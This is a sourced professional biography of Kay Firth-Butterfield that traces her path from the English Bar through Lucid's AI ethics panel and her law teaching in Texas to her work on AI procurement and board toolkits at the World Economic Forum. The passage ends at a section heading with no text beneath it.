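# Kay Firth-Butterfield: a professional biography

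## From the English Bar to teaching in Texas, up to 2014

Kay Firth-Butterfield is an English barrister and former part-time judge. In 2014, in Austin, Texas, she became one of the first people to hold a company post in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). From 2017 to 2023 she headed AI and machine learning at the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation of companies and governments that holds the Davos meeting. She now runs a consultancy, Good Tech Advisory. She came to AI governance from law rather than computing, and began working on it when few people discussed the subject, on which governments now legislate.

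AI governance means the norms, standards, internal company rules and laws that steer how people build and use AI. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, for example, the software's governance includes the discrimination law that binds the employer, any technical standard the developer follows, and the questions the employer asks the seller before buying. In a 2020 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Firth-Butterfield said she meant governance "with a small 'g'", ranging from norms to regulation.

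In England and Wales, a barrister is a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court and advising on them. Firth-Butterfield described a barrister to an American audience as the kind of trial lawyer who wears a wig and gown. Every barrister belongs to one of the four Inns of Court, the profession's societies in London, and only the Inns can "call" people to the Bar, or admit them as barristers (Oxford Law Faculty, 2019). A part-time judge is typically a lawyer who hears cases on some days of the year and practises law on the others.

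### Education and call to the Bar

Her first degree was from the University of Sussex. Published summaries differ on whether it was a Bachelor of Arts or a Bachelor of Laws, and the fuller biographies from her later associates omit the degree, so the question is unresolved. She trained as a barrister at the Inns of Court School of Law. She also completed the examinations of the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, the branch of the English legal profession that deals directly with clients.

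The year of her call to the Bar is more certain. Inner Temple's *Innerview* (2019), the newsletter of the Inn that had just elected her a bencher (a senior member), gives it as 1980. This is the only fixed date in her English career. The first sign of her interest in AI came about three decades later, and the sources cover the years between only in outline.

### Two accounts of her practice

Firth-Butterfield called herself "by background, a human rights lawyer" in the 2020 interview, but *Kay Firth-Butterfield* (2024), in the Financial Remedies Journal, describes her as a former family law barrister.

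Both labels could fit a single practice. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, and a barrister who argues about where a child should live is often arguing about that right. The labels could also belong to different periods. Stacey Ingram Kaleh, who profiled her for an Austin women's magazine, wrote that Firth-Butterfield moved to the United States to become a professor and to focus on human rights, which would make it more her academic subject than her courtroom one. A profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives her focus as human rights and human trafficking, but it covers her work as a barrister and as an American professor in the same sentence, so it doesn't show when that focus began. None of these accounts mentions a case she argued. She more likely practised family law in England and then taught human rights in Texas, but the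 evidence for this is a few words in short profiles.

It is also uncertain which chambers, the shared offices from which barristers practise, she belonged to. AI Speakers Agency's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, a page advertising her as a speaker, lists a position at Doughty Street Chambers in London among her early successes. A recent biography from Doughty Street Chambers lists her as an associate, alongside her present advisory work, but does not say that she practised there before she left England.

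She also worked in England as a mediator, arbitrator, business owner and professor of law, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge where she is an associate fellow. (A mediator helps the two sides of a dispute reach their own settlement, while an arbitrator decides it for them outside the courts.) CXOTalk's *Kay Firth-Butterfield, University of Texas, Austin*, a biography from her years at the Austin company, gives the same list in nearly the same words. The two texts almost certainly share a source, so they count as one piece of evidence. Neither names the business or the British university. The professorship is the oddest item, because in the other accounts she teaches only after moving to the United States.

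### Trying out as a judge

England lets lawyers sit as part-time judges at several levels before either side commits to a full-time appointment. In *What Do Judges Do in the Family Court?*, Delahunty (2017) described her work as a Recorder, a part-time judge at County Court level, which she combined with practice as a senior barrister. At a higher level, Mrs Justice Thornton sat as a part-time deputy High Court judge from 2017 and became a full-time High Court judge in February 2019, according to her official biography, *Mrs Justice Thornton DBE*, from the Judiciary of England and Wales.

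In *Private financial dispute resolution judge, West Sussex*, part of a Law Gazette series on legal careers, a family solicitor describes the more junior post of deputy district judge. After a one-week residential course and five days of watching other judges, the solicitor took charge of a courtroom. The first sitting was a list of 50 possession cases, in which the court decides whether people must give up their homes. Deputies move between courts and have to absorb a lot of unfamiliar material quickly. Each has a mentor, and a district judge observes and appraises them once a year. The judiciary can see how a candidate performs while the candidate learns what the job is like.

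Firth-Butterfield said in 2020 that she had reached the point of being a candidate for a judicial appointment. In Britain, she said, the system will "kindly sort of try out" such people to learn if they like the work and do it well. She did not know what the assessors had thought of her, but she concluded that the bench "wasn't the culmination of a career in the law that I really wanted". She had no complaint about the work itself. She said that she had long been interested in how technology affects people and their rights, and that turning away from the bench gave her the chance to rethink her career.

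She did not say which court she sat in, or when. AI Speakers Agency calls her a "Judge for the UK Ministry of Justice", but the ministry is a government department, so the phrase doesn't establish her rank or jurisdiction. The biographies also disagree on when she stopped. CXOTalk ("is a Barrister and part-time Judge") and the Leverhulme Centre both use the present tense, at dates when she was working full-time in the United States. Doughty Street calls her a "former Judge", and Kaleh writes of "a stint as a judge". These two descriptions fit her own account better, because it places the trial period before her move to Texas. The present tense may come from an older text, or she may have kept a formal appointment for some years without sitting much.

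### Teaching and writing in Texas

The accounts of her life give no year for her move to Texas. She moved before 2014, when she was already teaching in Austin, and probably before 2012, when an American textbook publisher brought out her first book. Firth-Butterfield's mother-in-law is Texan, according to Kaleh.

The Daily Texan, the University of Texas student newspaper, reported that her first teaching post there was at St. Edward's University, a Catholic university in Austin. It is less clear what she taught at first. In the 2020 interview, she recalled coming to Austin to teach AI, law and international relations. According to Kaleh, she mainly taught human rights and covered the relationship between people and intelligent machines as a topic within it. Kaleh's account fits better with Firth-Butterfield's publications from those years, which were about trafficking. Firth-Butterfield was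 already head of AI at the Forum when she gave her own account, and she may have combined later courses with the earlier ones.

She also took two master's degrees at St. Mary's University in San Antonio, a Master of Laws and a master's in international relations, conflict and security. Doughty Street and the Leverhulme Centre both credit her with advanced degrees in law and international relations, though neither names the university. The subjects match the reasons she gave in 2020 for going to Texas, which included her own study of AI in law, international relations and geopolitics.

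Great British Speakers, another agency that represents her, adds that she taught cyber law and cyber warfare at St. Mary's law school as an adjunct professor (a part-time teacher without a permanent post). This is plausible because her degrees are from the same university and emphasized conflict and security, but the agency's page is the only source for the claim and gives no dates.

Kendall Hunt published her two textbooks on human trafficking, *Human Rights and Human Trafficking* in 2012 and *Laws on Human Trafficking*, written with Tina Miranda, in 2013. Great British Speakers, a speakers' agency, dates both books to 2012 and reverses the title of the first. Another agency, AI Speakers Agency, lists the second as *Domestic Laws on Human Trafficking*, which would limit its subject to national law.

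Firth-Butterfield may have been working on a third book. Kaleh reports that she was writing on human rights, with a chapter on how humans and AI interact, when a chance meeting led to her first AI job. The meeting took place in 2014, after both trafficking books had come out, so the chapter must have been for either a revised edition or a separate work. If Kaleh's chronology is right, Firth-Butterfield was writing about AI before she had a job in the field.

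### The 2011 TIME article

Firth-Butterfield traces her interest in AI to "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", a TIME article she read in 2011. The article was about the singularity, which The Daily Texan describes as a hypothetical future in which technological growth becomes uncontrollable.

The IAPP profile describes two of the article's forecasts. Computers would be capable of human-level intelligence by 2030, and by 2045 the total amount of artificial intelligence would be about a billion times the sum of all human intelligence. The second forecast compares all machine intelligence with that of the whole species, rather than one machine with one person. Together, the forecasts imply that within 15 years of machines matching human intelligence, people would account for only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking.

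She told The Daily Texan that the article made her wonder what humanity would look like if people were "interacting on a daily basis with something as powerful as this machine". According to the IAPP, it also made her think about the role that governance should play.

Others have since used the 2011 date when presenting her. Inner Temple's *The Social Context of the Law* records that the barrister Anneliese Day, introducing her at a panel in February 2024, credited her with work since 2011 on responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI so that it is safe, fair, explainable and accountable. Great British Speakers counts her as a leader in that field only from 2014, which is the safer date for her professional work, because between 2011 and 2014 she was teaching and the books she published were about trafficking. The year 2011 marks the start of her interest, though she also seems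 to have placed that earlier. In the 2020 interview she said that technology's effect on human rights was already on her mind when she gave up the idea of becoming a judge. Both accounts can be true if a general concern with technology came first and the TIME article focused it on AI. Her first post in the field followed in 2014, when she met the head of the Austin company Lucid on a flight from London.

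## First posts in AI ethics, 2014 to 2017

Michael Stewart, the head of Lucid, asked Firth-Butterfield if she would like to be his chief AI ethics officer as they got off a ten-hour flight from Heathrow to Austin, she told MIT Sloan Management Review. She put the meeting down to luck and recalled that Stewart was already thinking about AI ethics when few people besides her were. He had worked on AI in Austin since the early 1990s, according to *Michael E. Stewart*, an undated biography. Her job at Lucid was to set up an ethics advisory panel and help staff develop their product responsibly, according to the University of Notre Dame, where she was later a visiting scholar.

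### Lucid and Cyc

The product was Cyc (short for "encyclopedia"), a store of common-sense facts with a reasoning engine. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford in 1984 to start it, and over three decades his team entered by hand facts that people know too well to mention. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives some examples: an apple falls if you let go of it, and an apple is not bigger than a person.

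The engine combines such facts with rules to reach conclusions that nobody entered. In Lucid's work for financial firms, for instance, Cyc used an organisational chart to establish that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. It applied a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, concluded that these two did, and flagged a possible case of insider dealing.

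Most AI now uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit many examples. Nobody writes its rules, so it is often hard to find out why it gave a particular answer. Cyc, by contrast, can list the steps behind each answer. Lucid used it to find patients for clinical trials at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could see why the software had picked each patient. Firth-Butterfield told a Cambridge audience in January 2016 that this "logic chain" let people check how the machine reached its answer, according to Elektor's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World*. The drawback was that Lucid's staff had to interview experts and read a client's documents before Cyc could work in a new field.

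Lucid's publicity blurred this difference. LBB's *Publicis.Sapient Acquires Stake in Artificial Intelligence Company Lucid* (2015), which announces a marketing and consulting group's investment, attributes Cyc's ability to explain itself to "deep learning", a form of machine learning that is notoriously hard to explain. It also claims that Cyc cut the time a heart centre needed to find patients for clinical trials from 2–4 weeks to 2–4 minutes. Xconomy's *Austin’s Lucid Aims to Make Artificial Intelligence More Human* reports Lucid's claim of a 10,000-fold speed-up at the Cleveland Clinic. Two weeks is about 10,000 times as long as two minutes, so these are probably the same claim, and both come from the company.

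Lucid hoped Cyc would be a commercial success, but it never took off, as the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote after Lenat's death in *Doug Lenat 1950-2023*. Marcus had told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that he was eager to see what would emerge. Liu (2025) judged in *Obituary for Cyc* that the project had failed. It had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work and grown to about 30 million statements, but the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

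### The Ethics Advisory Panel

Lucid had announced its Ethics Advisory Panel by October 2015, when a blog reposted Havens's Mashable article about it, *The importance of human innovation in A.I. ethics*. Havens called the panel the first in the industry.

Firth-Butterfield planned a panel of about 12 people, including AI researchers, ethicists, lawyers, policymakers and representatives of groups that AI would affect, such as children. Five members were active in January 2016. Xconomy names two members: Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

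The panel was to advise Lucid's leaders on important decisions and on how customers used the software. It was also to join the public debate and support other organisations in the field. Firth-Butterfield named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. According to Havens, someone from her office sat on every core product team.

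She also described how Lucid protected the panel's independence. Lucid had set it up before deciding how to bring Cyc to market. Elektor reported that the panel had its own budget and that its chief officer answered to the chairman of the board instead of the chief executive. A chief executive who wants to close a sale has a strong motive to overrule an ethics officer, but the board, which the chairman leads, can overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

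At Lucid, however, the chairman and chief executive were probably the same man. Havens called Stewart "founder, chairman & CEO" a few months before the Cambridge lecture, and Firth-Butterfield described the man on the plane as "chair and CEO". Craft's *Lucid.AI*, an undated directory entry, also gives him both titles. Someone else may have chaired the board in January 2016, since press reports from that February and March call Stewart only chief executive, but they name no other chairman. If he did hold both offices, the reporting line offered no protection, because she would have had to take any complaint about Stewart to Stewart himself. The separate budget may have helped more, although a founder in both posts could probably have cut it.

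Her later recollections also suggest that the panel had less influence than its design implied. She told Kaleh that she constantly had to justify her work to business leaders and board members, and that she was excluded from meetings and media opportunities. Kaleh doesn't name the company there, but the passage is about the job that began at Lucid.

Only one decision is publicly linked to the panel. Firth-Butterfield told Havens that the panel had advised Lucid's leadership on the recent signing of "the LAWS letter". LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, so this was almost certainly the 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The signing was a public stance and did not test whether the panel could stop a sale. There is no public example of the panel turning away a customer or changing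 the product, although Lucid's new investor planned to use Cyc for targeted marketing and financial trading.

Firth-Butterfield left Lucid in about the autumn of 2016. In CXOTalk's *AI*, an interview that seems to date from late that year, she said she had moved to a new organisation within the last month. Stewart was still running Lucid in August 2018, and his later biography calls him founder and chairman of Lucid.ai and Krisis.ai. That biography stresses his concern for responsible AI but does not mention the panel, which may not have lasted long without her.

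### The "first chief AI ethics officer" claim

Firth-Butterfield's best-known credential is that she was the world's first chief AI ethics officer. Her biographies on the OECD's AI website and the Forum's website both include this claim, and Poughia (2025) quotes her making it in *Conversations with Trailblazing Women*.

Her title at the time was Chief Officer of the Ethics Advisory Panel. Havens used it in 2015, as did the 2016 notice for her Cambridge lecture, Talks.cam's *Lucid AI's Ethics Advisory Panel*, and EU Agenda's biography of her for a November 2016 conference. She has given two accounts of the later title. In 2020 she said that Stewart had offered her the post of "chief AI ethics officer" as they left the plane. In 2025 she said, "I had to come up with a name", and added that she might now choose Trustworthy Technology Officer or Responsible AI Officer. Kaleh's version, in which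 Stewart offered a job that "became" the first such post, fits the 2015 and 2016 documents best.

The panel also took shape more slowly than the 2014 date suggests. According to the notice for the January 2016 lecture, she was "in the process of creating" it, though some months earlier Havens had described it as already functioning. Five of about twelve members were in place, so both descriptions were partly true. She may well have advised Lucid's staff from 2014, but the panel of which she was chief officer barely existed for some of that time.

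Google had a rival claim to the first ethics body. It reportedly agreed to create an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, but a Google press officer confirmed to Havens that nothing about the board was public. CXOTalk's biography of Firth-Butterfield makes the narrower claim that Lucid had the only "public facing" panel of any AI company. She said in late 2016 that DeepMind's board had helped bring AI ethics to the media's attention. Google's example doesn't refute the claim about her job, since a board isn't an officer, but it does show that a company could take up AI ethics without saying publicly who was in charge of it.

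The IAPP has used more careful wording: "first-known" in its profile of her, and "one of the first" in the summary of *The genesis and evolution of the AI governance profession* (Casovan and Firth-Butterfield, 2024), a recorded conversation. Ashley Casovan, who spoke with her in that recording, had previously run a non-profit that Firth-Butterfield helped to found, so this caution came from a friendly source. The evidence supports "first-known" at most, because she held a company job in AI ethics in 2014 and no earlier holder of a comparable job is publicly known.

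### Law teaching at the University of Texas

During these years Firth-Butterfield was also an adjunct professor at the University of Texas School of Law. She and Derek Jinks taught a course there on the law and policy of AI, which was one of the first on the subject, according to Kaleh.

The closest thing to a public syllabus is the University of Texas School of Law's *SMNR*, a course listing from about spring 2017. The course was a writing seminar that required a paper from each student. Its topics included privacy, legal personhood for robots, criminal and civil liability, driverless cars, job loss, autonomous weapons, cloning, synthetic biology and superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task). They also included the singularity, the subject of the TIME article that first interested her in AI. The required books were Jerry Kaplan's *Artificial Intelligence: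 What Everyone Needs to Know* and *Robot Law*, a collection edited by Ryan Calo and others. The listed topics did not include bias in automated decisions, which became one of her main themes.

The seminar was the first course offered by the Consortium on Law and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CLEAR), which she co-founded at the university's Strauss Center for International Security and Law. The Strauss Center's *About the Program* says CLEAR was meant to bring academics, industry and government together on the legal, ethical and policy problems of advanced AI and robots. Her university and company work overlapped. *Austin CEO talks about artificial intelligence* (Airhart, 2016) reported that Stewart spoke at the center in February 2016. CLEAR continued after she joined the Forum, and a later event covered the Forum's guidelines for governments that buy AI.

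Her biographies from these years list no articles of her own on AI and law. According to the Notre Dame biography, she had already discussed humans and intelligent machines in the last chapter of her trafficking book, which it dates to 2011. If this is correct, the chapter was already in print at the time of the flight, when Kaleh describes her as writing it. The same biography dates her move to the United States to 2008, which agrees with her remark in late 2016 that she had moved about eight years before.

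Her fullest statement on AI and law from this period is the CXOTalk interview. Lawyers are "always catching up", she said, because courts in a common law system can't decide a question until something has happened and someone has brought a case. Until then, regulating a new technology depends on legislation or on companies regulating themselves. She wanted companies to take responsibility for a product from the first idea to its sale and use. She also expected that lawyers who once cross-examined a driver would have to examine an algorithm instead, by questioning an expert on the system.

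The other guest, David Bray of the US Federal Communications Commission, suggested that software used in California bail decisions could make them fairer by ignoring irrelevant facts such as race. Firth-Butterfield replied that recent research on sentencing models had found that people of colour still received heavier sentences. They also disagreed about jobs. Bray compared AI with the arrival of the car, which put people who looked after horses out of work. She answered that a groom could learn to polish cars, but that moving from manual labour to coding was a much bigger step. She described herself as "a historian by background" and added that the industrial revolution had hurt a great many people over a long period, and that the AI revolution looked likely to be much faster.

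### The IEEE initiative and the Asilomar principles

Firth-Butterfield became vice chair of an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2015. Its main publication was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations for building such systems with human well-being as the priority. The IAPP names her as an author of the document, but it was a collective work and her biographies don't identify which parts she wrote.

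In January 2017, Firth-Butterfield attended the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. The conference produced the Asilomar principles, a list of short statements on how AI research should proceed and what it should aim for, and she signed them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview*, she said she was looking for practical uses for such discussions, for example in IEEE standards.

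Several of her comments on individual principles drew on her background in law and international relations. On shared prosperity, she said that AI could benefit all of humanity or could widen the gap between rich and poor, both between countries and within them, and she found a wider gap unacceptable. On autonomous weapons, she opposed any arms race, "particularly this one", and was terrified that police might use such weapons at home. She wanted the privacy principle to begin with AI's power to analyse data and to present people's right to control their data as the consequence. She argued that people should be able to sell their data, but that society should encourage them to share it for public health.

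Her whole answer on value alignment, the principle that highly autonomous systems should have goals that match human values, was "Yes!" This is the closest of the five principles to the technical problem of keeping very capable AI under control. She still took advanced AI seriously, saying that AI would bring profound change even before it was advanced and that people were bad at planning so far ahead.

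In the 2020 interview, Firth-Butterfield dated Asilomar to 2015 instead of 2017. She had just given 2015 as the year for her IEEE role and may have confused the two dates. The mistake makes it look as if she helped draw up AI principles two years earlier than she did.

### From AI-Austin to the Responsible AI Institute

After Lucid, Firth-Butterfield co-founded AI-Austin, a non-profit, and ran it as executive director. Shah reported in *Austin Innovators Form Group to Promote Ethical Use of AI Tools* that local entrepreneurs and investors had formed it with city officials and the University of Texas. Its leaders included Stewart; Manoj Saxena, a former IBM Watson manager; and Tom Meredith, a former finance chief of Dell who had invested in Lucid. The group planned to work on healthcare, legal and ethical frameworks, smart-city programmes, and retraining for people whose jobs AI would change.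 Firth-Butterfield was also a partner in a business called Cognitive Finance at this time, according to WFEB's *Dr. Kay Firth-Butterfield*.

She left for the Forum in 2017. *Austin Group Joins Other Tech Efforts to Promote Responsible AI Use* (Shah, 2018) covered a second Austin organisation, AI Global. Its founders included Stewart, Saxena, the university, the insurer USAA and Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI. AI Global opened an online marketplace for AI tools, using an interface from CognitiveScale, which Saxena chaired. Shah reported that if developers used a standard way to describe what their tools did, others could test the tools for fairness in a standard way too.

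AI-Austin was very probably the forerunner of AI Global, since largely the same people led both and the dates fit. AI Global (2019) gave 2017 as its founding year. The organization announced its new name, the Responsible AI Institute, in *What's in a Name?* and afterwards dated its work from 2016, the year AI-Austin began.

By then AI Global's main project was certification, which would let companies show that independent assessors had checked how they used AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, joined AI Global in developing the scheme (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2020). Firth-Butterfield endorsed the scheme as the Forum's head of AI, lending the Forum's name to an organisation she had helped to found.

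Accounts differ on her role in the founding. Her Forum biography and Stewart's biography both call her a co-founder. A press release from the Responsible AI Institute lists only organisations as founders: the university, USAA, the health insurer Anthem, CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation. Saxena, the institute's chairman, has written on its website that he founded it. Shah's 2018 article supports Firth-Butterfield's claim to be one of several founders. She was working full-time at the Forum while the organisation grew, and Casovan, who came from the Canadian government, took over as executive director in August 2019.

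## Head of AI at the World Economic Forum, 2017 to 2023

Firth-Butterfield joined the Forum in 2017 as head of AI and machine learning, with a seat on its executive committee. In an early 2024 profile, Time reported that she left in April 2023 after five and a half years, so she probably started around October 2017. In the 2020 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, she described the job as working with companies, academics, governments, international organisations and civil society to think through how to govern AI. The Forum cannot make law, so her team wrote advice and persuaded governments and companies to try it.

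### The San Francisco centre

The team belonged to the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco, named after the Forum's term for the spread of AI and other recent technologies. The centre drafts guidance for new technologies and tests it with partners, and sister centres elsewhere adapt the results to local law. The Brazilian centre, for example, is a partnership between the Forum, the federal government, the state of São Paulo and private companies, according to Langevin, who led its AI projects.

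The team's best-documented project, on AI procurement, began in November 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box. Project overview* (2020). The British government's Office for AI, Deloitte and Salesforce each lent staff, known as fellows, to the Forum. Splunk, a data software company, helped run workshops with officials, academics and campaigners. Drafting took ten months, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines*. British departments then tested the draft, and the Forum published the finished toolkit in June 2020. By then more than 150 people had taken part.

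Firth-Butterfield is not among the five lead authors or the dozens of contributors credited in the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020). The guidelines can be called hers because she headed the team and spoke for it in public. In 2022 she also co-signed the foreword to a follow-up paper.

### Norms before regulation

In 2020 she mainly emphasised the softer forms of what she called governance "with a small 'g'", saying that AI, "we feel, is less susceptible to regulation". She still expected some law. The European Union wanted to regulate uses it classed as high-risk, such as facial recognition and AI in hiring. She thought many other uses carried less risk, and that businesses wanted to adopt them "wisely". For those she favoured soft governance, meaning toolkits, guidelines and workbooks that are not legally binding.

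A year later she gave law and softer measures more equal weight. In *On Responsible AI* (2021), an interview with the blogger RVZ, she said that AI needed every type of governance "from norms to regulation depending on risk". Asked whether soft or hard mechanisms would work better, she answered "both". The EU proposed its AI law between the two interviews, which may explain the change of emphasis.

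### What a public buyer has to do

Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend about 12% of GDP on procurement, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022). Because they buy so much, they can influence how companies build AI without passing a law, by refusing to buy systems that nobody can explain or audit.

The Forum's toolkit has ten guidelines. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which the Office for AI developed with the Forum and published on 8 June 2020, arranges much the same advice in four stages.

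The first stage, preparation, is the longest. The buyer puts together a team that includes procurement staff, data specialists and people who know the service. The team checks whether suitable data exists, because there is little point in discussing AI without it. It also looks for gaps and bias in the data, and decides what bidders may see. The team then writes an impact assessment, which describes whom the system would affect, what could go wrong and how to reduce each risk. It can't finish the assessment until it knows which system it will buy, so it returns to the document at set points and decides each time whether to go on. The team also talks to suppliers early, without giving any of them an advantage.

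How much of this a buyer should do depends on the risk. The Forum's text puts spam filters at the low end and systems for policing, social services and hiring at the high end, where someone could lose a job or their liberty because of a mistake.

At the second stage, publication, the buyer invites bids by describing a problem and letting suppliers propose the technology, which need not be AI. The buyer discloses known flaws in the data and asks how bidders would handle them. Bidders must also explain what kind of model they use, how they choose its variables and where its training data came from. The buyer settles who will own any new algorithm and who is liable for which failures.

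The third stage is choosing a supplier. The team looks for evidence that each bidder tests its models under varied conditions, guards against discrimination and has applied its ethical rules on real projects. The team can get better evidence by buying in steps. In the British GovTech Catalyst scheme, five companies received up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks, and the best two then received up to £500,000 each to develop a product.

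The last stage covers the life of the contract. A model can lose accuracy as circumstances change, so the buyer and supplier agree on how to keep testing it. The supplier trains the staff who will use the system, and the contract specifies what happens to the data when the system is retired.

The hardest choice in the process is how much accuracy to give up for a model that is easier to explain. Both texts warn buyers against "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow. The Forum's version acknowledges that neural networks often predict better than simpler, more explainable models, but it gives no rule for making the choice.

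### The British pilots and other early cases

In Britain, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and the Food Standards Agency used the guidelines in real purchases. Staff at the Department for Transport and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, among others, tested them in workshops. According to a World Economic Forum press release (2020), this testing led to clearer step-by-step documents, which departments then used, and NHSX, the health service's technology unit, also took up the guidance. The press release does not include results for the two purchases.

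The workbook for the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* describes how Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency used a model to help choose which garages to inspect. The agency supervises 23,000 garages that carry out the MOT, the country's compulsory vehicle test. Its suppliers built a model that grouped garages by how they tested, including how long each test took and when it took place, and gave each garage a risk score. A person still decided whether to act on the score. Examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by 50%, and disciplinary action against garages rose.

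The guidelines probably contributed little to this, since the system was already producing results when the workbook came out. The agency had not asked for AI and saw its potential only when it read the bids. But the case suggests that the advice is sound. The agency described the problem instead of a product, as the guidelines recommend, and this worked well. It did not follow another recommendation, to plan early for the system's upkeep, and ran into trouble there.

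India's patent office made a more basic mistake by requiring models to be 75% accurate without defining accuracy or giving bidders past data to train on. It dropped the requirement after bidders raised concerns.

The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority used the guidelines to buy a chatbot that would let its executives look up performance data. The purchase took five months, which the team thought was too long, so the authority created a faster process for buying AI, with standard templates and a list of pre-approved suppliers. Such a list saves time, but it could shut out the new and small companies that the guidelines are meant to help.

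### The Brazilian pilots

The Brazilian centre ran two pilots in 2021. The first was with Metrô de São Paulo, the city's underground railway, which wanted cameras and sensors on its trains to spot track that needed repair. Track problems had disrupted the service for 1,840 minutes over about four years and affected some 460,000 passengers.

Brazilian officials often buy through lowest-price auctions, which are a poor way to choose a complex system. Metrô instead used a legal procedure for commissioning technology that doesn't yet exist. The centre adapted Canada's impact assessment for automated decisions to Brazilian law, and Metrô published the result, Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment, with its request for bids. But the railway was still "preparing to buy" in May 2022, according to *AI Procurement in a Box* (Langevin, Fassio and Pigot, 2022), so the pilot had tested the paperwork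 for a purchase but there was no system yet to evaluate.

The second pilot, at the Hospital das Clínicas, Brazil's largest health complex, focused mainly on preparing for AI. The hospital had more than 60 separate IT systems and began combining their data in a single store. The store was unfinished in 2022 but had already helped to train a model that supports the diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. The Forum concluded in its 2022 paper that many public bodies need a "phase zero" to prepare their data, equipment and staff before they try to buy AI.

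The same paper identified a bigger limitation, which is that governments build much of their AI themselves and advice to buyers does not cover it. In Brazil, public bodies had built at least 33 of 44 known tools internally, and in the United States, more than half of the federal tools in one survey were built in-house. The paper recommended impact assessments for systems built in-house too.

Two years after the launch, with pilots or trials in five countries, the World Economic Forum acknowledged in the paper that "more evidence is needed" that procurement pushes the market towards ethical AI. The paper proposed indicators for future pilots, such as the number of workshops held, guidelines applied and risk assessments completed. These would show whether officials were following the advice, but not whether the people affected by a system were treated any better.

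### Did the advice become law?

Time reported that her work advising the UK and Brazil "made its way into law". The documents do not support this for the UK. The British text is guidance for central government departments, and other public bodies "may also follow" it. The government's website describes it as a "summary of best practice". The binding rules on public purchasing are separate, and the guidance is written for readers who already know them. It was to be updated as the government's use of AI developed, but its publication page lists no updates after the first day.

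Later British guidance is not much stricter. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* links to the 2020 text and describes two newer documents. Departments must follow one or explain why they have not, and the other is a set of optional questions.

In Brazil, the centre published its own procurement guide in March 2022, and Langevin sent advice drawn from it to the Senate, which was working on an AI law. This connects the guide to legislation, but the advice was only a submission to lawmakers, and it came from the Brazilian centre rather than Firth-Butterfield.

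Time may be right in a weaker sense. British buyers are told to include relevant codes of practice in their contracts where suitable, and Metrô put the main AI risks into its request for bids. Once a supplier signs a contract with such terms, a court can enforce them, so the guidance can bind a supplier on a particular sale if the buyer chooses to use it.

### Toolkits for boards and executives

Her team also surveyed company directors and found that they "didn't really understand artificial intelligence terribly well", as she put it in 2020. In response, the team produced an online toolkit, *Empowering AI Leadership*, which explains the technology and a director's duties when the company uses it. The toolkit has long lists of questions for directors to ask, with separate sets for those who sit on the audit committee, sit on the risk committee or work on strategy.

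She told RVZ that people had downloaded the toolkit more than 50,000 times by September 2021 and that many boards had said it was useful. The downloads show that people were interested in the toolkit, but not that any board changed a decision because of it.

In 2020 the team was preparing a similar toolkit for chief executives and other senior officers. She wanted understanding to spread from the top down and from the bottom up, and mentioned a Finnish company that required every employee to learn something about AI. A related project, led by Salesforce, collected companies' good practices in the responsible use of technology. Drawing on that work, she advised companies in 2021 to set up ethics advisory boards or internal teams "and then follow the advice". Her experience at Lucid may explain why she added that companies should follow the advice.

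### Children and smart toys

At the Forum she also worked with UNICEF on research into how children use AI, and organised a Smart Toy Award to encourage careful use of AI in toys. She told Time she was concerned that parents let children play with such toys with "no understanding of what our children are learning" or where their data goes. She opposed keeping AI away from children, because they would need it at work, but wanted teachers to stay in charge of it in the classroom.

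The profile gives no dates for the research or the award and reports no effect on the toy industry. An award can give careful manufacturers some publicity, but it has little influence on careless ones because they don't have to enter.

### Ten themes in 190 sets of principles

By 2020, companies, governments and campaigners had published many statements of AI ethics, including the Asilomar principles, which she had signed. She said in the 2020 interview that her team had looked at more than 190 of these statements and found about ten themes that were "ubiquitous". She listed safety and robustness, accountability, transparency, explainability, the interaction of people and machines, and benefit to humans. Her answer to people who ask whose ethics AI should follow was that there were ten things people care about "wherever we are in the world".

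Published reviews support the first half of that claim better than the second. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents and found that transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but no principle appeared in all of them. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) found eight themes in 36 documents. Eight and ten are compatible, because the number depends partly on how finely the reviewer divides the themes. "Ubiquitous" is probably too strong, however. Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents disagreed about what the shared words meant and how to put them into practice, and that richer countries had produced most of them. Agreement among these documents is therefore weak evidence of what people everywhere care about.

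In 2021 she used the same figure to make a different point. She told RVZ that over 190 organisations had felt the need to write principles, which she called a sign of "serious problems with the way we use the tech".

### The argument over soft governance

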